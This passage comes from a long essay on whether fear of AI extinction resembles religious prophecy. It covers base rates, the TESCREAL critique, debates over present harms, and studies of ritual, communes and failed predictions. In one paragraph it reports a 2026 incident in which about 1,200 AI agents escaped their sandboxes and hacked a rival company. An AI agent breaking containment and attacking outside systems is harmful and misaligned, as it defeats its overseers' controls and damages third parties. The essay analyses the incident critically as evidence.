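Briggs answered that the right class for comparison was claims that a godlike creature is coming, with paradise for those who prepare and death for those who don't. That class is broader than religion but narrower than all drastic change. This answer has some merit, because the commenter had chosen three warnings that came true. A fair count would include secular warnings that failed, such as the young Yudkowsky's expectation of a war fought with nanotechnology. It might also include the broken promises of AI researchers. A British government review in 1973 found widespread disappointment with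 the field, and from 1981 Japan spent about $850 million on a computing project that achieved little. More recently, predictions have been too cautious, and Croft observed that the pace of progress has surprised the companies themselves.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice of class. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next claim in a class will come true from the record so far. If *s* of *n* past claims came true, then:

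chance that the next one comes true = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above zero when nothing in the class has ever come true. To update the estimate on new evidence, we can convert it to odds and multiply by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose, for illustration, that none of 100 past claims came true. The rule gives the next claim a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, which is odds of 1 to 101. If we then find evidence that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 50 to 101, or about 33%. Now suppose that we instead choose a class of 30 warnings, of which 3 came true. The rule gives 4/32, or 12.5%, which is odds of 1 to 7, and the same evidence raises the odds to 50 to 7, or about 88%.

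| Reference class | Starting estimate | After evidence 50 times likelier if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 came true | 1% | 33% |
| 0 of 10 came true | 8.3% | 82% |
| 3 of 30 came true | 12.5% | 88% |

A poor record is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't show that none exists. Two people who agree about all the evidence can still reach very different estimates because they started from different reference classes. The calculation doesn't show which class is right, and the figure of 50 is invented. Someone who thinks the evidence about AI is worthless should use 1 instead and stay at 1%.

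The row for ten claims matters because Laplace's rule treats every past claim as a separate test. One commenter asked how many independent messianic claims there have been, since most religions don't have one and Christianity accounts for much of the list. If 100 failed dates come from ten traditions that kept revising their predictions, counting ten failures may be fairer.

A list of past extinction warnings can also contain only failures, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. This doesn't excuse the failures of prophets who promised a kingdom of heaven, since people would have been alive to see it arrive. Nor does it excuse people who calculated dates from scripture, because their method has had no successes of any kind.

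Briggs's argument works best against people who rely on the judgement of others. One commenter asked many effective altruists why they feared AI, and one of the first answers was often that a lot of smart people were worried. Anyone who fears AI for that reason should consider the poor record of other close-knit groups that expected the end of the world. That record matters less to someone who has examined the arguments directly. Another commenter compared this to hearing the world's most optimistic man praise the weather on a fine day, when you may distrust his opinion but can also look at the sky.

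Later in the same discussion, Briggs said that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong, but that people from cultures shaped by Judaism and Christianity may use messianic language whenever they try to express large hopes and fears. Briggs now thinks the first point doesn't justify complacency about AI.

Even if the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe were only 1%, we would still have to decide what to do about it. *Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and quotes a critic's remark that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Its title refers to a rule of risk assessment, which is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The rule's drawback is that it obliges us to consider every catastrophe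 to which somebody can assign a probability. That probability needs some support, so the rule can't replace evidence.

### Beliefs that meet a need

According to the second argument, people believe superintelligence is dangerous because the belief meets a need, and they would therefore hold it whether or not it was true. If so, their belief is no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

Epstein traces the need to our fear of death. He draws on the psychologist Ernest Becker, who thought that people go to great lengths to deny that they will die, and suggests that some people aren't satisfied by money or fame and want "a story so big it makes religions of antiquity seem small". This explains belief in uploading well, but it doesn't obviously explain belief in extinction, which few people find comforting. Johnson's explanation, in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (2026), is that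 prophets of destruction also promise salvation, and that their fear disguises a faith in technology. Some of the newcomers Ozy Brennan described in writing about rationalist groups were also attracted by the satisfaction of being one of the few who know.

But if Becker is right that people go to great lengths to deny death, they are probably also quick to dismiss warnings that we may all die soon. His theory gives us a reason to distrust both people who fear AI and people who don't, so we can't use it to choose between them.

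The origin of a belief counts against it only if the process that produced it would have done so whether or not it was true, and nothing else supports it. Forall's announcement that AI systems are suffering meets both conditions for anyone who doubts his trance. Even then, we have no reason to accept the belief, but it might still be true.

People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat a suspicious origin as a disproof, or as an answer to evidence that doesn't depend on the origin. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. It does sound like Genesis, and Lemaître's faith may have made the idea easier for him to entertain. But in 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe,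 and pointing to the theory's religious associations could not answer that evidence.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, comes close to the fallacy of judging an argument by its origins. In an Associated Press story carried by the National Catholic Reporter, Baker says that people who warn of extinction are often thinking magically because of science fiction they presumably read when young. They may well have read a lot of it, but the quality of an argument about how a capable system might behave depends on its reasoning, not on what its author read.

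*Will AI lead us to extinction?*, an article in the Catalan newspaper Ara, uses the origin of the fears more carefully. It points out that rationalist ideas have influenced many leading AI companies, and that rationalists take it for granted that AI will transform the world. So when a chief executive from that culture speaks gravely about the future, he hasn't necessarily discovered anything frightening. This inference is sound, because he is about as likely to speak that way whether or not the danger is real. In the earlier calculation, we should therefore multiply by something close to 1. But the inference applies only to what executives say, so it doesn't weaken any evidence that others can inspect.

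Belief in scheming machines might have a different origin, the human tendency to see intentions where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the psychologist Justin Barrett's theory that humans detect agents too readily. Our ancestors lost little by mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator, but could be killed if they mistook a predator for a bush. Barrett used this theory to explain belief in gods.

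The tendency was visible in November 2026, when a Microsoft outage, a halt to US flights, failures at several banks and other incidents occurred within days of each other. Some people suspected a single hidden cause, possibly a rogue AI. *AI Apocalypse Redux* (Shermer, 2026) found separate and mostly dull explanations, including a software bug and a router upgrade.

Barrett's theory gives us a good reason to check such suspicions, but it doesn't show whether they are correct. Our ancestors became quick to suspect hidden agents because some bushes did conceal predators. Freire and colleagues themselves caution that attributing mental states to an AI system isn't always a mistake. They also describe "agentic tools", systems that pursue the goals people give them with some independence but without human-like intentions. Such a system could do great damage even if it had no mind.

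The likeness to religion does make public concern weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* cites a Pew survey in which about four in ten American adults said we are living in the end times. Many people in such a country will be receptive to a story about the end of humanity, so Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival is poor evidence that the concern is justified.

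### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, trace the beliefs to seven movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), extropianism (settling space and creating new kinds of minds), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Religion News Service reports that Torres sees the dispute between accelerationists and their opponents as a "clash of eschatologies", or rival doctrines about humanity's ultimate fate, within one futuristic faith.

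Gebru and Torres make two main claims, which Silva (2026) summarises in *Whose Safety?*. They trace the bundle to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, from which they say it took its ideas about IQ and intelligence. They also argue that its utopia and its apocalypse depend on each other, because a technology that could create paradise could also destroy us. On their account, the threat makes believers want to be the first to build AI. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky for his part in OpenAI's founding fits that description.

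The claim about eugenics is less useful. SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) objects that eugenics was ordinary science at the time, so connections to it are too common to discredit anything by themselves. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which Gebru's own field uses every day. If AI researchers have inherited a crude idea of intelligence, a critic can show that the idea is wrong without tracing it to Galton.

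In a reply in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan concedes that the acronym TESCREAL helps outsiders see assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, though both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to how much Republicans and Democrats would seem to have in common to a medieval peasant. But Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all, when many effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

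Torres objects on moral grounds that people who expect paradise might do anything to protect it, including neglecting people alive now. Brennan answers that large funders in effective altruism support charities for present people as well as future ones, and that nobody rearranges their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting the future. People who work on AI risk typically think the danger is likely and close, so their disagreement with Torres is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they hold any theory about the distant future.

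Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Since Torres rejects the supposed faith but favors much the same policy as Yudkowsky, it is hard to treat support for that policy as a sign of the faith.

Brennan's defence is less reassuring about the fringes. Hubbard's account of MAPLE includes the reasoning that Torres fears, and in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's offices. Movements should take responsibility for discouraging violence, but violence doesn't show whether their beliefs are correct, just as John Brown's killings in Kansas didn't make slavery less wrong.

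### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

The third argument can succeed even if the danger is real. Its premises are that the public and its institutions have limited attention, that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, and that those harms deserve it more.

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts us from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised a similar concern about vivid stories, saying that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but don't mean that the greatest risk lies there.

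Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second premise. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce that concern.

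This is good evidence against a common claim about the public. But survey respondents can easily worry about two things at once, whereas legislatures have limited time in session and foundations have limited money. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about ethics. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers per year rose from about 35 to about 1,290. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

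These figures show that safety research grew faster, but not that it took papers or money from ethics. The contrast between 11% and 78% is also partly due to the definitions. Silva put each paper in one category and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would normally count as ethics. Silva has better evidence in the companies' own safety frameworks. Most of them, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. This matters because a company with limited staff will test for whatever its framework lists.

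Some people explicitly rank extinction above other harms. Silva quotes Max Tegmark as saying that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". But the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of Tegmark's meeting, covers present harms as well as superintelligence. In that case, the fear of extinction brought allies and attention to other causes.

Hope may distort priorities more than fear does. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* explains that if a general AI could solve every other scientific problem, building it would be the only problem that mattered. This belief encourages "faith-based investment strategies" in data centres. People who fear extinction would mostly be glad if that money went elsewhere.

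Writers on the left were divided in September 2026. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes no side, arguing that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not extinction is among them. This position seems sensible where one law would help with both extinction and other catastrophes, such as a law that makes developers liable for damage. It is less helpful to a regulator who must choose which of two tests to fund.

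Ball suspects in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story of extinction. Companies may well profit from sounding powerful, but they can't have invented the fear, because Yudkowsky was warning about unaligned AI in the early 2000s, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### The evidence of 2026

Some of the evidence that bears directly on the danger is now quite ordinary.

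*The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) recounts the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, hacked into a rival company. At a minimum, a basic safety measure failed. How much more the incident shows depends on the agents' instructions. If someone had told them to attack a practice target and they reached a real one, the main lesson is that the sandboxes were too weak. If nobody had asked for an attack, the agents also chose harmful means to some other end, which is closer to what alignment researchers have long predicted.

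In November the European Commission disclosed that hackers using AI tools had broken into its personnel systems, as Shermer notes. The breach is evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but not that machines are escaping control, because people intended the harm and used AI to help them do it.

Insiders' estimates of the risk are a different kind of evidence. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%, and repeats another writer's complaint that the figure came from nowhere. The figure is not a measurement. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, added that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. They may be alarmed because they know more, but people who already expected AI to transform the world were also more likely to apply for those jobs. Knowing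 how often people who joined for the salary have since become alarmed would help separate these two explanations.

The break-in is better evidence, because investigators can examine what the agents did without relying on anyone's temperament. Suppose, only for illustration, that such an incident is three times as likely if the warnings are right as if they are wrong. Someone who started at 1% should then move to about 3%, and someone who started at 12.5% to 30%. A single incident won't bring them into agreement, but further incidents, or several years without any, could bring them much closer.

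## What shared ritual and purpose do for people who expect catastrophe

Some people have concluded that AI will probably kill them, and many of them hope that shared rituals and a shared purpose will help them carry on with daily life. Researchers have tested most of the claimed benefits, but almost always on people with other worries. There is fairly good evidence that rituals make people feel they belong, but much weaker evidence that they relieve the fear of death.

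### Fear of death

In the 1980s, psychologists turned Ernest Becker's ideas about the denial of death into an experimental programme called terror management theory. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes the theory's claim that awareness of death would terrify us without protection, so we rely on two buffers. One is a shared worldview, which offers either an afterlife or "symbolic immortality", the sense of belonging to something permanent. The other is self-esteem, which we gain by living up to that worldview. The theory also holds that when we think about death consciously, we push the thought away, perhaps by turning off the news. Once the thought has left our attention but still lingers in the mind, we defend our worldview more strongly.

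In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own deaths and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short distraction, everyone rates an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. Many studies found that people who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly.

Larger studies have mostly failed to find this. In the Center for Open Science's Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 people. The effect size *g*, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect is probably tiny and may be zero. *Many Labs 4* says that confidence in the theory now requires a convincing new demonstration, but allows that reminders of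 death might matter only in certain political climates.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported more failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?*, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* added two more, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) pooled 64 results on a related prediction, that people reminded of death follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34, but it fell to between −0.36 and 0.15 after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

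Part of the theory has held up. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and confirmed that an experimenter can bring death-related thoughts to mind. However, the effect was stronger without a delay, which fits poorly with the theory's usual prediction that the deeper defences appear after one. One psychologist who has argued with the theory's supporters for three decades still believes in the original effect because his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times.

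Even if the early results had held up, they would show only that frightened people defend their worldview, not that a worldview makes them less frightened. Surveys of religious people are more direct evidence. The psychologist Jonathan Jong and his colleagues reviewed about a hundred of them in 2017 and found that more religious people were, on average, only slightly less afraid of death. If belief in heaven reduces that fear so little, an evening of songs about an indifferent universe probably won't reduce it much more.

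People who expect extinction also can't count on symbolic immortality, such as the sense a dying teacher may have of living on through former pupils. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2013) asked readers to imagine learning that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their own peaceful deaths. He thought many would lose interest in projects such as curing cancer, even if they had never expected to see the results. If he is right, people who expect extinction need purposes that don't depend on posterity. Ozy Brennan's 2024 Solstice about everyday lives came closer to offering such purposes than songs about the far future do.

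### Belonging

In his 1912 book, Durkheim explained how rites bind people together. He relied on other people's reports of Aboriginal Australians, who spent part of the year in small scattered groups and then gathered for ceremonies. He called the excitement of these gatherings "collective effervescence". People who chant and move together feel a force greater than themselves, which Durkheim thought was really the power of the group. They attach the feeling to a shared symbol, such as the clan's totem, which helps revive it after they go home.

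Researchers have since measured something like this at a fire-walking festival in the Spanish village of San Pedro Manrique, where they fitted heart monitors to walkers and spectators. The walkers' heart rates rose and fell in time with those of friends and relatives who were watching, but not with those of unrelated visitors in the same crowd. A newcomer who knows nobody at a Solstice may likewise get less from it than the regulars do.

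Singing seems to help strangers bond more quickly. In 2015 the psychologist Eiluned Pearce and her colleagues followed new adult education classes for seven months. The singing classes grew close faster than the classes in crafts or creative writing, but the others had caught up by the end. Fast bonding suits an event that brings hundreds of near-strangers together for one evening, though the study also suggests that other shared activities can build the same closeness over several months.

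The best comparison for a ritual without a god is the Sunday Assembly, a secular congregation that the comedians Sanderson Jones and Pippa Evans founded in London in January 2013. Its members sing pop songs, listen to a talk and have tea. *United on Sunday* (Charles, van Mulukom et al., 2021) measured social bonding and mood before and after Sunday Assembly meetings and Christian services. Bonding increased by comparable amounts in both, and people whose mood improved more also bonded more. In a smaller five-week experiment, 21 people practised spiritual yoga while 19 did the same movements in a secular version, and the spiritual content again made no difference to bonding. Bonding was predicted by a good mood and a feeling of connection to something bigger than oneself, and the future of humanity could presumably provide that connection.

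Measurements taken within an hour or two of a song don't show whether people's lives improve. *Do You Need Religion to Enjoy the Benefits of Church Services?* surveyed conservative religious, mainstream religious and secular congregations, and found that people who felt more connected to their congregation reported a better quality of life. But people whose lives are going well may find it easier to make friends there. A 2018 study by Michael Price and Jacques Launay partly addresses this problem by following Sunday Assembly members over time. Members' wellbeing improved, which Price and Launay credited to social interaction.

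The Assembly has found it hard to last. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Sunday Assembly Timeline*, it needed a larger hall within months and was soon planning to expand. But it split in November 2013, its New York chapter closed in 2016, and by 2019 journalists were reporting on its struggle to survive. A congregation can make people feel close without giving them enough reason to keep coming for years.

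This should apply to people who worry about AI, because the mechanism doesn't depend on what the group believes. Many Berkeley rationalists also share houses and offices, which probably help them more than a yearly ceremony can. People elsewhere who fear AI and know nobody else who does have more to gain from a ceremony, but they are the least likely to live near one.

### Sustained effort

Groups that depend on shared work attract free riders, who enjoy the benefits but leave the work to others. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, if a group demands that members give up alcohol or hand over their property, people who aren't serious will stay away, and those who join can trust one another.

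*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compares what 83 communes in nineteenth-century America demanded of their members with how long the communes lasted. The demands included giving up meat, tobacco or alcohol, living in celibacy, wearing plain clothes and limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes demanded more than secular ones and generally lasted longer. Among the religious communes, those with more demands lasted longer, but among the secular communes, extra demands made no clear difference. The main finding concerns the total number of demands, so it doesn't show whether any particular demand helps a commune last.

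Sacrifice didn't help the secular communes, and Sosis has drawn on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport to explain why. Rappaport argued that ritual makes certain ideas sacred and therefore beyond question. A believer who gives up meat because God requires it has no reason to reconsider after a bad harvest, but a member of a secular commune who gives it up because somebody argued that this would make life better can reasonably ask whether it has. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) summarises another explanation, from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. In their theory, members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a hard life now doesn't show that the commune has failed.

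Both explanations imply that rationalists would find the effect hard to reproduce. Rationalists are supposed to question things, so if someone told them to give up coffee to prevent extinction, they would ask for a calculation showing that it would help. MAPLE could demand more because many of its residents believed the training led to enlightenment.

The link between religion and survival may also be weaker than it looks. Bader and his co-authors cite an earlier count of 143 American communes, in which 63% of the religious ones but only 17% of the secular ones lasted ten years. They point out that most such studies didn't control for other factors. When they did so in their own analysis of 454 modern communes, religion had no significant direct effect on whether a commune still existed five years later. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, had already lasted longer,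 or owned their land.

The data leave out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are some of the most demanding and durable religious communities in America. Controlling for age may also hide part of religion's effect. If faith kept a commune going through its first twenty years, the analysis would count its later survival as an effect of age. Still, the correlation between owning land and survival is useful, because secular communes can buy land too.

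A group's survival is also different from its success, as Bader and colleagues stress. A commune that farms peacefully for a century has arguably achieved its aim, but a group that wants to prevent extinction could last just as long without affecting what AI companies build.

### Moral direction

A shared purpose should also guide how people act, and a ritual should remind them of it. In a 2010 study of charitable appeals in an online auction, the political scientist Neil Malhotra found that religious people responded more than others did on the day they attended worship, but not on other days of the week. If reminders wear off within a week, a ceremony held once a year can't do much to guide people's conduct the rest of the year.

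Urgency can also keep people from acting on a moral message. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help an injured stranger. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Preparing to talk about the Samaritan had no reliable effect, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

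People who think the world may have five years left are always in something like the experiment's hurried condition. In an extreme case, Hubbard describes persuading a distressed woman to sign a legal waiver for MAPLE. The experiment was small and lasted a few minutes, so it doesn't show how common such lapses are among people who fear AI, but it suggests that a group with an urgent purpose shouldn't count on its ideals to keep its members kind.

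### Coordination

Public rituals may help people act together by letting them know what everyone else has seen. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that many people will join a risky action only if they expect others to join. So besides supporting it themselves, they each have to know that the others support it and that the others know this too. People learn all of this at once when they face one another and say the same words.

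Moving together may also help. The psychologists Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath (2009) had 30 students walk around a campus in groups of three, some in step and others normally. The students then played a game in which each picked a number from 1 to 7 without consulting the others. Everyone earned the most if all three picked 7, but a person who picked high earned less if anyone else picked low. Those who had walked in step picked higher numbers. AI safety is similar in that the least careful company may decide what happens to everyone. But a player gains nothing by picking low if the others pick high, while a careless company might win the market.

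Ruffle and Sosis tested cooperation among members of Israeli kibbutzim, communities that traditionally shared their property. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much to take from a shared envelope of 100 shekels. The experimenters increased whatever was left by half and divided it between them, but if the two tried to take more than 100 in total, both got nothing. Religious men took less than religious women, secular men or secular women. Men do most of the collective praying in Orthodox Judaism, and the men who took part in it more often were also more cooperative.

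Religious women are a useful comparison because they hold the same beliefs and live in the same places as the men. But the men who came to pray may already have been more cooperative. The players also knew that the other person belonged to their own kibbutz. The experiments on common identity suggest that wider loyalties exist too, but a choir in Berkeley mainly builds trust among people who already agree about AI. That trust makes it easier for them to organise a protest or share research, but it doesn't extend to a rival laboratory, let alone another country.

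Frightened people may also be less eager to join a religious group than they say. LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that studies religion experimentally, reports that it had 811 secular people from the United States and Poland play an economic game in which some faced unreliable partners. Many of those who did said they would be willing to join a religious group, but facing unreliable partners had only a weak effect on what they actually did. Anyone planning a new faith for people who fear AI therefore has reason to expect fewer people to join than say they will.

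### Distress and burnout

No published study appears to have measured distress or burnout among people who work on AI risk and compared them with similar people in other jobs. Members of the movement often worry that their younger colleagues will burn out, but nobody seems to know how many do, or whether ritual makes burnout less likely.

The closest research is on climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed.

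The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala has studied how young people cope with worry about climate change. Her 2012 survey of 293 twelve-year-olds distinguished three approaches. Some children played down the problem, for instance by telling themselves that people exaggerate it. Others looked for things they could do to help solve it. In the third approach, meaning-focused coping, children acknowledged the problem but also found reasons for hope, such as the growing number of people who take it seriously.

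| How children coped | Engagement with the environment | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Playing down the problem | Lower | No clear benefit overall |
| Concentrating on solutions | Higher | More negative feelings |
| Finding meaning and hope | Higher | Fewer negative feelings, more satisfaction with life |

Children who focused on solutions felt worse mainly because they also worried more, and those who also found meaning were partly protected. In interviews and written answers, young people also described distraction, such as doing something fun to stop thinking about the climate. Distraction differs from denial because a person can stop thinking about a danger for an evening without doubting that it exists. Arnold offered his audience a similar break by telling them they could step outside during the dark part.

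Ojala surveyed the children only once, so cheerful children may have found hope more easily. Her results are even harder to apply to people who fear AI, because several items in her measure of meaning were about trusting scientists, politicians or humanity in general to deal with the problem. Arnold told his audience he didn't think they would make it, so he couldn't honestly offer them that kind of hope. He could only offer other sources of meaning, such as company, honesty and doing a job well, and Ojala's survey doesn't show whether those work without the hope.

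Acting with others may help people cope with the expectation of catastrophe. Sarah Schwartz and her colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and found a weaker link between climate anxiety and depression among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning, but not among those who took individual action, such as recycling. If the result carries over to AI, people who fear it would do better to join a campaign than to read about the danger alone. But depression may also make students less likely to take part in collective action, which could explain some of the result.

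Talking about a shared fear can bring people closer and still make them feel worse. Amanda Rose and her colleagues (2007) followed 813 children and teenagers for six months to study "co-rumination", in which friends discuss their problems at length and dwell on how bad they feel. Those who did it more became closer friends, but the girls also became more anxious and depressed, while the boys did not. Adults in a group house who discuss the end of the world every evening might follow either pattern, so a ritual of grief shouldn't be judged only by how close people feel afterwards.

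### When the predicted date passes

Groups sometimes predict a catastrophe that doesn't happen. For decades, most people's idea of how such groups react came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets were sending messages through her handwriting. According to the messages, a flood would devastate much of North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. On the last night the members removed all metal from their clothes and waited, but no saucer came. Early in the morning Martin reported a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

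According to the book, the believers had avoided publicity until then but now eagerly sought it. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with the facts. If they have given up jobs and friends for a belief, it may be easier to look for converts, whose agreement is reassuring, than to admit the mistake.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's newly opened papers and found much of it false. The group had been trying to win converts for months. Martin's closest ally, the physician Charles Laughead, had sent her prophecy to publishers, and a magazine had printed it in September. The psychologists also counted similar events differently depending on the date. When Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December,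 they took it as a sign of little interest in recruitment. When she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, they took it as a sign of great zeal.

The observers had also interfered with the group. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the light only after he had come back and announced that his doubts had gone. Another observer faked messages from space. The group scattered within weeks, and Martin later told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up.

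Kelly's case is stronger on recruitment than on belief. Laughead's later suggestion that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted" sounds more like he was reinterpreting the prophecy than giving it up, and he and Martin went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their belief in UFOs deepened. Gulyas also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance can hold up without this case, which seems right, since psychologists have tested it in many other ways. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that Festinger and his colleagues fit the theory fairly well themselves, because they responded to their own failed prediction by winning converts to it.

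Leland Jensen, who led a small Baha'i sect in Montana, and his deputy, Neal Chase, made twenty predictions of nuclear war or lesser disasters between 1979 and 1995. For *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) observed members throughout this period, and some of the researchers spent the night of the first predicted disaster in the fallout shelters.

The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. They issued press releases insisting they had been right, and Chase once claimed "a 100 percent track record". Ordinary members, however, were confused and demoralised after the first failure in 1980, and stopped looking for converts. Before the second date, in 1986, many were saying Jensen might be mistaken, and hardly anyone prepared. By the 1990s most ignored the dates. They still believed in Jensen's mission, but they put their energy into committees,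 a choir and a local television show.

This also contradicts a theory of Yudkowsky's. In "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", which drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, he argued that moderates leave first when a prophecy fails, so the people who remain are more extreme on average. In Montana, the members who had stayed through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take later predictions seriously.

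Groups may not usually last that long. Kelly's other article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that scholars have mostly studied groups that survived, because those that collapse leave less to study. He finds that even among the published cases, the most common outcome is that the group ends. Groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on one person's revelations.

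People who fear AI rely on arguments and experiments that outsiders can check, so a failed date would probably hurt them less than it hurt Martin. Many also give probabilities. Suppose you are evenly divided between an alarmed view, which gave a 50% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, and a calm view, which gave 1%. If the ten years pass quietly, your confidence in the alarmed view should become:

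(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.99) = about 34%

| Chance of catastrophe per decade on the alarmed view | Confidence in it after one quiet decade | After five quiet decades |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 38% |
| 50% | 34% | 3% |

Hubinger, whose estimate for this decade was above 10%, could therefore reach 2030 and reasonably remain almost as worried as before. This reasoning is sound but also convenient, because no single quiet year can embarrass someone who makes such forecasts. The calculation also depends on the alarmed view's figure staying the same. A group that moves its date every few years without lowering its confidence behaves more like Chase.

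A decade without catastrophe might also mean that the warnings worked. Martin made the same claim in the message about the light, but such claims are sometimes true. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong that January. Investigators could examine the repaired code and see what it would have done without the repairs. People who say their campaign prevented an AI catastrophe should be able to name the system that a company decided not to build and explain why it would have been dangerous.

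Judging by the Montana group, slow drift is at least as likely as a dramatic collapse. People at AI safety organisations might keep their jobs, attend the conferences and sing at the Solstice, but gradually stop expecting anything in particular. That would be comfortable if the danger had passed, but would leave them poorly prepared if it had only been delayed.

### Keeping the group while changing its mind

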